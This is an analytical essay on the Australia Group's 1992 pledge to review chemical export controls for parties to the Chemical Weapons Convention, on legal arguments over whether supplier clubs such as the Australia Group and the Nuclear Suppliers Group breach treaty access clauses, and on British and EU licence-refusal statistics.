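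The promise came near the end. The United Nations disarmament yearbook for 1992 gives its main sentence in English. The members would review their measures to stop chemicals and equipment from spreading for purposes contrary to the convention "in the light of the implementation of the Convention". They would do so "with the aim of removing such measures for the benefit of States parties" that were "acting in full compliance with their obligations under the Convention". The members added that they intended in this way to contribute to more trade and exchange of technology.

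The yearbook refers to the members' "readiness" to carry out the review. The French text uses the firmer *s'engagent* ("undertake"). In both versions, though, the members promise only to carry out a review with the aim of removing the controls.

The promise applied only to parties to the CWC, so members could go on controlling exports to all other states. It covered chemicals and related equipment but not biological items.

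### What the promise bought

Delegates expected to finish the Convention's text the following day, but a group of developing countries was still asking for amendments, one of which would have lifted existing restrictions on the chemical trade between parties. That morning, Canada's ambassador, Gerald Shannon, asked why they had not yet withdrawn their proposals, most of which restated positions that others had already rejected.

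Most of the amendments failed to win consensus, and the chairman of the negotiations produced one more revision. According to the UN yearbook, the final bargain included a commitment by the Australia Group that "reinforced" the treaty's own undertaking on trade restrictions, and an additional seat for Africa on the new organisation's executive council. The exporters' commitment, made outside the treaty, was a weaker version of what the developing countries had wanted the treaty to include. On 3 September the Conference agreed by consensus to send the text to the UN General Assembly.

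It is hard to say how much the statement O'Sullivan read out contributed to that consensus. Pakistan and China still complained about Article XI, and the record does not show that any delegation dropped an objection because of the statement. But any member of the Conference could have blocked the text, and none did. The resulting treaty did not expressly require the exporters to dismantle their controls.

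The promise gave buyers little to rely on, because it set no date for finishing the review and no test of full compliance, and it left the judgement to the exporters. If Kenya had asked Germany in 2000 to stop requiring licences for cyanide, Germany could have replied that the review was still going on or that it wasn't yet sure of Kenya's full compliance, and Kenya would have had nobody to appeal to. The members could easily have written something firmer, such as lifting controls three years after entry into force for any party against which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had made no adverse finding.

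The words "undertake to review" are stronger than those the Zangger Committee's members used in their letters to the IAEA, so this statement has a better claim to be legally binding. But at most it bound the 22 governments to carry out an honest review.

At least one official from a member government already doubted that the controls would end. *Confidential Conference Notes* (1992), a participant's record of a seminar held in England seven weeks later, reports that Johan Molander of the Swedish foreign ministry argued that export controls must continue because the convention was not enough. He also argued that the convention's parties must get better treatment than countries outside it, and thought that experience with the Non-Proliferation Treaty had not been good in this respect.

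### From reaffirmation to silence

The Bulletin's 1993 editorial took the promise at face value and said the members should next agree on procedures for the review. It also warned that the group was badly placed to judge other countries, since none of its 25 members was African and Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America had only one each. Even states in full compliance, it said, would see such a group as discriminatory. The editorial argued that if the convention created enough confidence, surveillance would be sufficient, without measures that inhibit peaceful trade.

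In October 1995 the Australia Group (1995), by then 29 countries and the European Commission, reaffirmed its commitment of August 1992. In the same paragraph, the members said that their licensing already complied with Article XI because it was aimed solely at preventing help to banned activities. If that was right, a review had nothing to remove, and the commitment was nearly empty. They added that active weapons programmes continued in some countries, and that neglecting export controls would amount to "tacit support" for making weapons of mass destruction.

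The statement a year later was vaguer. When the treaty was one ratification short of the 65 it needed, the Australia Group (1996) welcomed the treaty's coming entry into force and reaffirmed members' "previous expressions of support" for it. The members did not mention the 1992 statement or removing any controls. They said export controls would remain an essential practical means of fulfilling the convention's obligations.

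The US Senate then made the group's survival a condition of American membership. On 24 April 1997, five days before the CWC entered into force, it approved ratification by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. In the seventh, the Senate declared that the collapse of the Australia Group, or a substantial weakening of its controls, would be a fundamental change in the circumstances affecting the convention's object and purpose. In treaty law, a fundamental change of circumstances can be a ground for leaving a treaty.

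Before the United States could deposit its ratification, the president had to certify that every member of the Australia Group had assured Washington, at the highest diplomatic level, that the group's controls were fully compatible with the convention, including Article XI, and that it would maintain such controls against countries outside the group. The president also had to report every year on whether the controls remained as effective as before. The United States ratified on 25 April.

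The second assurance is very difficult to reconcile with the 1992 pledge. The pledge had distinguished parties that complied with the treaty from everyone else, whereas the Senate's condition distinguished members of the Australia Group from non-members. Brazil and India had both ratified the CWC by April 1997 but did not belong to the group, so they were favoured under the pledge but not under the condition. The other members had an obvious motive for agreeing, since a chemical weapons treaty without the United States would have been much weaker.

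After the convention entered into force, discussion of the pledge more or less stopped. The group's background paper, written after its 1999 meeting, says members agree that the group has a "continuing role" in harmonising licences. It acknowledges members' duty under Article XI to review national trade rules and says the group's work should take the convention fully into account, but it does not mention the pledge. All members still required licences for the same 54 precursors.

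### The treaty's lists and the group's lists

The convention has trade rules of its own, so the group's controls matter to a treaty member only where they go further.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|
| Listed chemicals | 43 entries in 1997 (12 in Schedule 1, 14 in Schedule 2, 17 in Schedule 3); 47 since 2020 | 54 precursors in the 1990s |
| Toxins | 2, both in Schedule 1 | 19 from 2002 |
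| Disease-causing organisms | None | Lists for human, animal and plant diseases |
| Manufacturing equipment | None listed | One list for chemical plants, one for biological work |
| Sale to a treaty party | Schedule 1 only for a few purposes and with advance notice; no licence required for Schedules 2 and 3 | Licence |
| Sale to a non-party | No Schedule 1; no Schedule 2 since April 2000; end-use certificate for Schedule 3 | Licence |

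The numbers of chemicals in the schedules and on the Australia Group's list cannot be compared directly, because some schedule entries are families that cover very large numbers of related substances. The schedules are also meant mainly for inspections, and Schedule 1 consists largely of finished weapons agents that hardly anyone trades. The Australia Group's list is for licensing officers, so it concentrates on ingredients that firms buy and sell every day, only some of which are also in the schedules.

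The convention and the Australia Group differ most on Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in bulk. Under the convention, an exporter can sell them to a country that has not joined, as long as that country's government certifies what the buyer will use them for. Australia Group members require a licence for some of the same chemicals even when the buyer's country has joined and accepts inspections.

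### Six reasons for continuing

Members have given several reasons for keeping the controls, and each has to explain why they should apply to treaty parties in particular.

Many states were outside the treaty in its early years, and four still are. This was always a reason to control exports to those countries, and the pledge allowed members to do so. It is little reason to control sales to Kenya, which is a party to the treaty. A Kenyan firm might resell the goods to a non-party, but a ban on re-export would largely address that risk.

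Later events supported the suspicion that some parties cheat. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and after its 2017 plenary the Australia Group noted that the OPCW had confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin at Khan Shaykhun that April. Inspectors worked in Syria for years without getting a full account of its programme. They made real progress only after the government fell in December 2024, and in May 2026 the OPCW reported a significant find of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment. The treaty's inspectors therefore could not reliably establish the "full compliance" that the group's members had referred to.

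But doubts about Syria or Russia don't explain why exports to a firm in Brazil need a licence. The obvious reason is that a cheating government could easily evade checks on suspect countries by buying through front companies in countries with clean records. That is a good argument for watching the whole trade. But any country can host a front company, so by the same reasoning no party to the convention could ever earn the relief from controls that the members said in 1992 they were aiming for.

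Gaps in the schedules are also a real problem. Article VI of the CWC obliges parties to ensure that toxic chemicals and their precursors, scheduled or not, are transferred only for permitted purposes. Licensing cyanide is a reasonable way to do that. For reactors, pumps and other plant equipment, an exporter must rely on the general duty in Article I not to help anyone make chemical weapons. The timing weakens this reason, because the members could see in August 1992 that the draft treaty contained no equipment list, yet they expressly included equipment in the pledge.

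Biological items are the strongest reason for keeping the group, but they don't justify its chemical controls. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and members revised their biological lists in 1995 after new revelations about Iraq's programme. The pledge did not affect biological controls. Members could have kept meeting in Paris every year to discuss biological items such as fermenters while lifting chemical licensing requirements for parties to the CWC.

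Terrorism is the one reason that arose largely after 1992. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo underground, and that October the Australia Group said recent developments had heightened its concern about terrorists. Japan was a member of the group, so a state's own good behaviour does not protect it from such attacks. But Aum bought most of its chemicals inside Japan through front companies, so export licences would have done little to stop it. Security Council Resolution 1540 later made it harder to argue that members should have no controls at all, though it does not require them to use the Australia Group's lists.

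Finally, the group still makes a legal argument from Article I. Its *Relationship with the CWC and the BWC* describes members' participation as an effective means of carrying out Articles I and VI. A government that ships precursors without any check does risk breaking Article I. But members presumably didn't think the article required a licence for every sale to a treaty party, because in 1992 they had offered to work towards dropping those licences. Article I lets governments choose how they avoid helping a weapons programme, and the Schedule 3 rule shows that the negotiators thought a certificate could sometimes be enough.

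Only two of the six reasons for licensing chemical sales to the convention's parties, cheating and terrorism, are both substantial and new since members made their pledge. Cheating was largely foreseeable, but Syria showed that inspections could miss more than their designers had hoped.

The group also served purposes that almost no treaty would have replaced, however many countries joined it. Its members share intelligence about who is trying to buy what, and according to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*, they consider whether they are willing to share intelligence with a country before admitting it. Governments also wanted to avoid embarrassment. McCormack thought that experiences like the West German government's over Rabta kept others in the group, and the group's own background paper mentions the demands of public opinion after the 1991 Gulf War.

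### The group from 2002 to 2026

In June 2002 the members adopted their first formal guidelines. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Australia Group Adopts New CBW Export Control Guidelines* (2002) reproduces the announcement. The guidelines included a catch-all clause, which no other supplier club had put in its public rules. Members also began to control knowledge transferred by intangible means, such as email. Citing concern about terrorists, they began requiring licences for fermenters of 20 litres or more, down from 100. They also added eight toxins to the biological list.

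The guidelines also contain a different promise about trade. According to Brockmann, governments that adopt them commit themselves not to impede trade or cooperation that "could not contribute" to weapons activities or terrorism. In 1992 the question had been whether the buyer's country was keeping its treaty obligations, but now it was whether the particular shipment could do harm. Officials can answer the second question much more easily, since a licence application contains evidence about the shipment but little about a state's compliance. But a country can't exempt itself from this test by keeping its treaty obligations, because most precursors could contribute to a weapon in the wrong hands.

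The Australia Group had 30 member countries in 1996 and 40 by 2007. Only two have joined since, Mexico in 2013 and India in 2018. Since 2014 governments have also been able to declare that they will follow the guidelines and lists without becoming members. Kazakhstan did this in 2015, and the next were Albania and Montenegro in 2025. Brockmann suggests that some governments may see this as second-class membership. Members have also made clear that making the declaration gives no automatic right to join later.

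By its fortieth anniversary, the group was describing itself as permanent. In a joint statement in July 2025, its officials wrote that it "will continue to set international standards" for controls on sensitive chemical and biological goods (Australia Group 2025). They restated their full commitment to both treaties but did not mention the pledge.

In 1992, members of the Australia Group talked of removing export controls on trade with parties to the CWC. Their June 2026 plenary in Paris was largely about such parties. Members expressed concern about weapons activities in Russia and Iran, which are both parties, and in North Korea, which is not. They deplored the confirmed use of riot control agents on the battlefield against Ukraine. After allegations that Russian forces had also used chloropicrin there, they renewed a call for other governments to adopt strict export controls on it. Chloropicrin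 is a choking agent that farmers use to fumigate soil. It is in Schedule 3, so the convention lets parties sell it to each other without a licence.

An OPCW official briefed the plenary on Syria, and the head of the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit also spoke, so the staff of both treaties evidently see the group as a useful partner. Technical experts discussed the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence, but the chair's statement reports no decision on it. A year earlier, The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025) had urged Australia to show the same leadership against AI-enabled weapons threats as it did in 1985, when the problem was mismatched national controls.

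### Kept, broken or never due

The members can fairly argue that they kept their promises to carry out a review and to help trade. In 1995 and 1996, they reported that each government was checking its rules against the convention. The licence requirement is a fairly mild restriction on trade, since officials refuse a licence only when they have a particular concern. The guidelines also let governments speed up licences for trusted buyers.

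The pledge to remove controls set no date and depended on full compliance with the Convention, which the members alone would judge. No treaty party could therefore have named a day on which Germany or the United States had to stop requiring licences.

By 25 April 1997, the members had assured Washington that they would maintain their controls against every country outside the group. That assurance was incompatible with their stated aim of removing the controls for treaty parties, unless they meant it to last only until the review was finished, which the Senate would not have accepted. They therefore gave up the aim before the convention entered into force four days later, and so before they could have reviewed anything "in the light of the implementation" of it. In this limited but important sense, they broke the pledge. Syria's later cheating gave them a much better reason to keep the controls,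 but it cannot explain a decision they made sixteen years before Syria joined.

Australia Group members could have run a small trial, replacing export licences with end-use certificates for one or two bulk chemicals sold to parties in good standing with the Convention. They could have monitored the trade and restored licences if problems arose. The group's statements of 1995, 1996 and 2025 do not mention such a trial.

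## The argument that the clubs break the treaties, premise by premise

The Australia Group made its 1992 pledge outside the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), so giving up the pledge's aim did not in itself break the treaty. Critics also make the more serious charge that the supplier clubs' controls have always violated the treaties' access clauses.

### Who makes the charge

Pakistan and China complained in 1992 that the draft CWC would leave the Australia Group's controls in place. In October 2002, with the convention in force, India told the convention's members that such controls violated it. In a speech included in the Acronym Institute's *Compilation of Statements*, Ambassador Shyamala Cowsik objected to "technology denial regimes operating outside the OPCW and in violation of the CWC", and said they targeted countries that had accepted all the convention's obligations. India has since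 joined the Australia Group.

Other speakers at that meeting were more careful. Pakistan's ambassador said that the convention's credibility depended on the assurances that developing countries had received "on behalf of the Australia Group", but did not allege a breach. Brazil argued that the treaty's own trade rules were legitimate because all members had accepted them, and that they did not need "restricted and plurilateral arrangements" to complement them. It admitted that members were reporting their chemical transfers inconsistently, but wanted the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to fix that.

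Iran's deputy foreign minister called the Australia Group an "interim arrangement" in *Statement by H.E. Dr Ali Khoshrou* (Khoshrou, 2004). He said its members had to review it, both under Article XI and because of their earlier political commitment. He also wanted a clear difference in treatment between countries that had joined the convention and those that had not.

Iran long maintained that it had developed its own uranium enrichment because the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) systematically denied it technology and fuel. The Carnegie Endowment (2011), an American think tank, noted that this claim resonated in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (2025), by Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, who work with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that the movement calls limits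 on peaceful nuclear transfers "inconsistent" with Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Pakistan, which is outside the NPT, has a different complaint, that the NSG applies a double standard in its treatment of India.

China belongs to both nuclear clubs and is now the most active critic of export controls. It sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on peaceful uses of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. According to Maletta and colleagues, votes in favour rose from 78 to 105, while votes against stayed at 53. Four other NSG participants, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa, supported all three resolutions. The Assembly adopted a fourth resolution in early December 2026. Wan and Cao (2026) report for China's state news agency, in *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, that a foreign ministry spokesman welcomed the vote and condemned the abuse of export controls to build a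 technological "iron curtain".

The resolutions are milder than the speeches. The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) expresses concern about "undue and increasing restrictions" and urges states not to maintain any that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken", a phrase close to one in Article XI of the CWC. According to China, as reported in Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), the 2026 text makes a similar request. But the 2024 resolution does not accuse any club of breaking a treaty, and it accepts that control arrangements can serve security while promoting trade. China has also lowered its demands. In 2022 it wanted negotiations on a universal system of controls, but by 2024 it mainly asked that developing countries help make the rules. The 105 votes are good evidence of discontent,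 but not that 105 governments consider the clubs illegal.

### Sanctions are a separate complaint

The clubs list items, and their members then check buyers of those items in almost every country. Sanctions target a particular country and can block goods that are on no control list. Critics often combine complaints about the two, and recent collective statements at the OPCW are mostly about sanctions.

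In November 2025 Uganda spoke to the CWC's members on behalf of China and the Non-Aligned Movement (2025). It called for the removal of "any discriminatory restrictions such as unilateral coercive measures", the usual UN term for sanctions that states impose without the Security Council. None of the statement's more than fifty paragraphs names the Australia Group or any other supplier club. The words "such as" mean the demand could also cover club controls. But the statement names Israel, Japan and the United States over other matters, so it could easily have named the group. Most of its comments on Article XI are about workshops, training and the OPCW's budget for cooperation.

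The Non-Aligned Movement (2020) had already used the same sentence about coercive measures without mentioning the group. The Non-Aligned Movement (2026) repeated the sentence in its March 2026 statement, just before condemning the fuel blockade against Cuba. Cuba has used the debates on China's resolutions to complain about American and European sanctions.

Iran's emphasis has changed in the same way. In 2004 it singled out the Australia Group, but Araghchi (2025), in *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs Before Thirtieth Session of the Conference*, did not mention the group. He blamed American sanctions, and the European countries that apply them, for continuing restrictions, and said the sanctions kept medicines from Iranians whom Iraq had injured with chemical weapons.

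Sanctions may well conflict with Article XI, and they are harder to defend than a control list when they stop goods unrelated to weapons. But the clubs did not impose the sanctions, so the harm from sanctions is not evidence against the clubs. The complaint about sanctions would also apply to the clubs if governments used them to enforce sanctions, as the 2024 resolution alleges some have tried to do. That would be difficult in the NSG, where China and Russia can each block a decision.

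### The argument in five steps

The case against the clubs themselves has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The access clauses impose legal duties.
2. Suppliers owe these duties to every party that complies with the treaty.
3. The clubs' controls restrict trade with those parties beyond what the treaty provides.
4. Nothing else in the treaty permits such restrictions.
5. Club members are therefore in breach.

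The conclusion is about members because a club is not a party to any treaty and so can't break one.

One weakness in the argument is that a duty to facilitate trade is different from a ban on restricting it. A government could require a licence for every sensitive shipment and still do a great deal to promote trade. The conclusion follows most directly where a treaty prohibits restrictions outright, and of the three treaties only the CWC does.

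### A duty to try or a duty to succeed

Exporters accept that the access clauses have some legal effect, but say that "facilitate" requires an effort and does not guarantee any particular sale. Christopher Ford, then a US State Department official, argued at the NPT's 2005 review conference that the words "fullest possible exchange" acknowledge that cooperation may have limits, and that no party has to supply any specific technology to any specific state (Ford 2005, *NPT Article IV*). He added that the United States had agreements allowing it to export reactors and fuel to 45 NPT parties. On this view, a government that cooperates widely has done its duty even if it turns some buyers away.

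Ford's wording made the duty sound weaker than it is. He said Article IV "calls on" parties to facilitate exchange, but in the treaty they "undertake" to do so. The Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* agrees with him that the right to nuclear energy depends on following the treaty's other rules, but reads this part of Article IV as creating "specific obligations".

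Critics can accept that the access clauses require only an honest effort and still invoke them, because a government that refused a harmless sale solely to protect a domestic firm would not be making that effort. The clauses therefore impose duties, but a single refusal is rarely enough to show a breach of the NPT or the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

### Who counts as a party in compliance

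Both sides agree that a state can't build forbidden weapons and still claim the treaty's benefits, but they disagree about who decides whether a state is building them.

Ford thought suppliers should look for warning signs and "verify the intent" of each potential client. The signs he listed included undeclared facilities, front companies, systematic deception of inspectors, and a nuclear programme that made more sense for weapons than for electricity. The Non-Aligned Movement and China say that the OPCW is the competent organisation to verify compliance with the CWC. They also object to accusations based on media reports and other open sources.

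A clean record with inspectors proves less than the critics assume. Maletta and colleagues explain that without an Additional Protocol, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't confirm that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities. At the end of 2024, 182 states had full-scope safeguards agreements, and 142 of them also had a protocol in place. For the other 40, a clean record is weak evidence that there are no secret facilities.

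Egypt denies that suppliers may demand an additional protocol before they cooperate, and the Non-Aligned Movement argues that the NPT requires only full-scope safeguards. Both are right about the treaty's text. But a country can meet the inspection requirement and still be breaking the ban on weapons, as Iraq did before 1991. If suppliers owe their duties to parties that actually comply, somebody has to judge compliance when inspectors can't see enough.

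### Whether a licence restricts trade

A government that requires a licence for an export can still grant it. Maletta and colleagues point out that the NSG leaves licensing decisions to governments and places no restrictions on particular countries, and they conclude that much of the criticism should go to individual governments. This is a reasonable defence of the club as an institution, but not of its members, which are those governments. If a German export rule broke the CWC, Germany couldn't excuse it by saying that it applies the rule on its own.

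Licensing also delays buyers who eventually get a licence, and the CWC covers restrictions that impede trade as well as those that stop it. Under the NPT and the BWC, however, it is hard to call a prompt, routine licence a failure to facilitate exchange.

The premise is most clearly true of enrichment and reprocessing plants, because the NSG's policy of restraint lets a supplier refuse sales that Article III.2 would allow.

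### What else could permit the controls

The members' main legal defence is their duty not to help weapons programmes, which they can hardly fulfil without checking buyers. The Australia Group calls its members' participation "fully consistent" with the CWC. For biological goods, it relies on Article III of the BWC, which it reads as obliging members to prevent transfers that might contribute to making biological weapons.

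Khoshrou complained that exporters interpreted Article I(d) of the CWC, the ban on assisting weapons work, in a way that left Article XI ineffective. This is sound as a point about interpretation, because almost any precursor can be misused, and Article XI would protect very little if every conceivable misuse justified a restriction. Both articles have a purpose only if a restriction responds to a real risk and is no heavier than that risk requires. A check on the buyer can pass that test, but a permanent refusal to sell to a whole country would need much better evidence.

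Under the NPT, the same defence is available only to the five nuclear-weapon states, because Article I forbids only them to help others get the bomb. The other 43 participants in the NSG, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, have no equivalent duty in the treaty. Their express duty as exporters is to require safeguards under Article III.2, and a sale to a buyer with full-scope safeguards already satisfies it. Therefore, when South Korea refuses to sell such a buyer an enrichment plant, it needs a different justification from the one available to the United States.

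Security Council Resolution 1540 is one possible justification for the restrictions. In *Statement by H.E. Dr Gregory French*, Australia's representative to the OPCW linked the Australia Group to the resolution while defending multilateral export controls in a 2024 debate on Article XI. The resolution requires export controls, so they can't be unlawful in themselves. But it also provides that its obligations must not conflict with the parties' rights under the three treaties, so an exporter can't use it to justify a restriction that Article XI forbids.

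Another possible justification is sovereignty. A state normally decides for itself what leaves its territory, so it doesn't need a treaty's permission to refuse a sale. If this is right, the fourth premise matters only where an access clause already prohibits the restriction. Critics answer that states give up some freedom when they sign a treaty, and that a promise to facilitate trade would be worthless if it didn't limit the supplier's freedom. The legal dispute over the NPT is largely about how much freedom suppliers gave up by making that promise.

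### Joyner and Ford on the NPT

Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, has developed the fullest legal case against the nuclear suppliers. On the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011), a week after the NSG tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing, he described supplier restrictions as "arguably" in breach of Article IV. Two years later he was more definite, in Arms Control Law's *Why Nuclear Supplier States are in Collective Breach of the NPT* (2013). His example was South Korea, which wanted a new agreement that would let American firms sell it enrichment and reprocessing technology. The US government was unwilling, and Joyner argued that this refusal violated the treaty because South Korea was a member in good standing.

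Joyner proposed a test to replace the suppliers' discretion. Under this test, the buyer must be a non-nuclear-weapon state party to the NPT with full-scope safeguards. If IAEA inspectors have produced no objective evidence of a false declaration or of diversion to weapons, supply should continue at the buyer's request. He would keep the most widely agreed of the NSG's terms, but the treaty would override any guideline that conflicts with it.

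His best argument is that the bargain is unbalanced if suppliers may decide for themselves when to share technology. Non-nuclear-weapon states made an absolute promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors check whether they keep it. The suppliers' side would depend on their own opinion, and nobody would check it. He cites the US Atomic Energy Commission's 1969 testimony to the Senate that Article IV would not stop it from choosing its partners case by case. But this testimony also hurts his argument, because the commission gave it in public before the treaty entered into force, and other governments could have known how a leading supplier understood Article IV.

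In *Misinterpreting the NPT*, Ford (2011) replied to Joyner's book on the treaty at a public discussion in Washington. He distinguished a right to do something yourself from a right to make others help you. He argued that suppliers must have discretion, because otherwise a nuclear-weapon state might have to keep supplying a country that was clearly using the technology to build a bomb. He also said that the treaty's drafters had rejected attempts to include real rights of supply. His essay *Evaluating the NPT* (New Paradigms Forum) describes efforts by several governments to insert specific sharing requirements. He noted that suppliers with and without nuclear weapons have consistently treated sharing as discretionary.

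The drafting history is Ford's best evidence, since negotiators who rejected a duty to supply specific technology are unlikely to have created one by implication. The suppliers' consistent practice is less persuasive because buyers have disputed it for decades, so it can't show that all the parties agree on what Article IV means. His point about a known bomb programme is correct, but it applies only when the supplier has good evidence against the buyer.

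Joyner also relied on the Lotus principle, which takes its name from a 1927 judgment and holds that a state may do whatever international law does not prohibit. By Ford's account, Joyner used it to argue that because the NPT does not prohibit enrichment, its members are free to enrich. But no article of the NPT prohibits a government from refusing to sell an enrichment plant, so a supplier can use the same principle to claim that it is free to refuse.

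A review of the same book, published by the Arms Control Association, accused Joyner of choosing his facts selectively and described him as treating the NPT as a contract with three equal purposes. But his claim about Article IV does not require the purposes to be equal, because even a minor promise in a treaty is binding.

Ford's argument about South Korea is the stronger one, because the NPT gives no country a right to buy an enrichment plant. But Joyner is right that a promise to facilitate exchange must rule out some refusals. A proposal by President Bush, which Ford defended in 2005, came close to breaking that promise. It would have limited sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to compliant states that already had full-scale plants, so a country without one could not have qualified, however good its record. The conditions that the NSG adopted in 2011 are easier to defend,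 because most countries could meet them if they chose.

At least one supplier has conceded that the rules for non-sensitive items may be too strict. According to Maletta and colleagues, France argued in 2004 that the right of access covered only these items, but it suggested reviewing the NSG's rules to avoid "unduly stringent" limits on them.

### The chemical and biological conventions

The charge is stronger against the Australia Group's chemical controls because the CWC bans restrictions that are incompatible with its obligations. When Germany requires a licence for a sale of cyanide to Kenya, the first three premises plausibly hold, so the argument depends on the fourth. Article VI probably makes that premise false for toxic chemicals such as cyanide, but exporting states have a harder time defending controls on manufacturing equipment.

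India therefore went too far in 2002 when it said that the control regimes themselves violated the convention. Requiring a licence is compatible with Article XI if officials grant it promptly to honest buyers, but a policy of refusing licences to one member's civilian industry without evidence against the buyers probably would not be. To test the charge, the OPCW's governing bodies could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, if the General Assembly authorised it, but they have never done so. Perhaps the developing countries and China have found the charge more useful in negotiations than they expect it to be in court.

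Some language agreed under the BWC supports the critics, including the parties' 1991 statement that Article III should not be used to restrict peaceful transfers. But if an Indonesian vaccine maker orders a 100-litre fermenter from Denmark, Indonesia can't cite an inspection report in its favour, because the convention has no inspectors. Denmark has promised not to help "any recipient whatsoever" to acquire biological weapons, and checking the buyer is close to the minimum it can do to keep that promise.

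The argument that club controls break a treaty is weakest here, though Indonesia could reply that exporters are partly to blame for the lack of inspectors. The United States rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001, so it is in a poor position to rely on their absence. That reply has much less force against Denmark, because the European Union had supported the protocol.

### Private judgement in place of inspection

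Critics can make a better case by arguing only that the treaties gave a common institution the job of judging compliance, and that suppliers have gone back to judging it themselves. This argument does not require them to prove a right to be supplied, or that every licence is a breach.

A country may open its plants to inspectors, who find nothing wrong, and still be refused a sale because of intelligence that the supplier won't disclose. If the item is dual-use, other NSG members will consult that supplier before approving the same sale. The buyer's government can't see the evidence or appeal to anyone outside the supplier's own legal system, whereas it could answer an accusation by IAEA inspectors before the agency's Board of Governors. The supplier therefore judges both the buyer and its own compliance with the duty to trade, even though the buyer has accepted judgement by an international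 body.

Part of this objection fails because inspectors and licensing officers usually check different things. The OPCW checks whether Kenya's declarations are accurate, but it doesn't certify that a particular mining company exists or that the company won't resell its cyanide. So if Germany refuses a licence because the mine's address is an empty field, it hasn't overruled the OPCW.

The objection is much stronger when Germany has no complaint about the mine but suspects Kenya's government of running a secret weapons programme. The convention gave that question to the OPCW, and Germany could raise it by requesting a challenge inspection. Exporters that act on such suspicions for years without taking them to the inspectors are substituting their own judgement for the treaty's procedure.

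Supplier governments have reasons to avoid the procedure. A formal accusation can expose an intelligence source, and an inspection that finds nothing may give a guilty government a clean record. Inspectors also miss violations. Under Arms Control Law's test, suppliers would have had to keep selling to Iraq until 1991, because the IAEA had produced no evidence against it. Ford's standard, however, could deny assistance to an innocent state. He said that suppliers should withhold assistance if they "believe" that a state is pursuing nuclear weapons, and a sincere belief can be wrong for decades if nobody else examines it.

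Private judgement is therefore defensible as a temporary measure and for doubts about a particular buyer, but much harder to defend as a lasting verdict on a government that the inspectors have cleared. This objection applies less to the Australia Group than it did in 1992, because under its guidelines members now judge the shipment rather than the buyer's government. It applies more to the NSG, whose participants can refuse a sale even when the buyer's country is in good standing with the IAEA. The NSG does not collect or publish figures on refusals, so outsiders can't tell how many came from doubts about a company and how many from distrust of its government.

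## How much peaceful trade the clubs prevent

The charge that the supplier clubs hamper development depends partly on how much peaceful trade they prevent, and there is no reliable estimate of that. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) publishes no refusal figures, but statistics from some of its members suggest that governments refuse only a small share of applications. A few countries could still be losing a lot of trade.

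### Refusals in Britain and the European Union

In 2025 the British government made 10,921 decisions on standard individual licences, which let one exporter ship specified goods to one recipient. It granted the licence in 95% of these decisions and refused it in 5%, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). The UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 3.6% for nearly the same set of licences, because it also counts applications for goods that turned out not to need a licence.

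Both rates leave out 1,226 applications that exporters withdrew or officials stopped, for instance because the exporter hadn't supplied information. If these count as failures along with the 501 refusals, about 11.5% of applications failed. Some exporters probably withdrew because they expected a refusal, but the government doesn't count them separately.

None of these percentages is a refusal rate for the goods on the clubs' nuclear, chemical and biological lists. The British figures also cover rifles, aircraft parts and encryption software, and the reasons for refusal don't show which cases involved the clubs' goods. In 2025 officials cited the risk of diversion 437 times and a catch-all rule on military use of unlisted goods 194 times, often giving more than one reason for a refusal. They never cited the criterion that covers non-proliferation treaties and export control regimes, but a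 refusal involving a chemical pump on the Australia Group's list could easily appear under diversion risk.

EU governments reported 487 denials of dual-use exports in 2024, worth €0.2 billion, against €77.6 billion of authorised trade. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026) puts the denials at 0.01% of the value of all EU goods exports, but that figure is not very informative because most exports need no licence. EU governments granted 18,549 individual licences that year, so denials were about 2.6% of licences and denials combined. Most other authorised transactions took place under EU-wide general authorisations, almost all of them for ten destinations such as Japan, Norway and the United States.

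The value of licensed goods is an even worse measure of trade. In Britain it fell from £143.0 billion in 2024 to £13.9 billion in 2025, although the number of decisions fell by only 4%. Exporters estimate the values themselves, and some apply for far more than they expect to ship. *UK Government Unveils 2024 Export Control Trends* (2025), a summary by the law firm Cooley, attributes £46.9 billion of the 2024 total to 54 licences held by a single exporter of information security products. The government does not yet publish how much exporters ship under their licences.

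For chemicals, the Australia Group says that its members' licensing has "a minimal impact on total trade" and affects sales only to a small number of countries. The first claim is plausible, but the second is true only if needing a licence has no effect on a sale that is eventually approved. According to the US Commerce Department's *Chemical Precursors and Associated Equipment, Technology and Software*, the United States in 2001 required a licence to export precursors to any country outside the group. Honest buyers in all those countries therefore had to wait, unlike buyers in member countries.

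Amy Smithson of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, addressed the dispute in *Separating Fact from Fiction*, which the Federation of American Scientists dates to 14 March 1997. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) entered into force six weeks after that date, so Smithson could not have measured how the controls affected trade between members once the treaty bound them.

### Sales that never reach the statistics

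A firm that expects a refusal may not apply. Officials told the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, for its review *Nonproliferation* (2002) that Australia, France and Japan were among the countries that informally discouraged applications they would probably deny. If an official persuades a firm not to apply, the sale is lost but no refusal appears in the figures.

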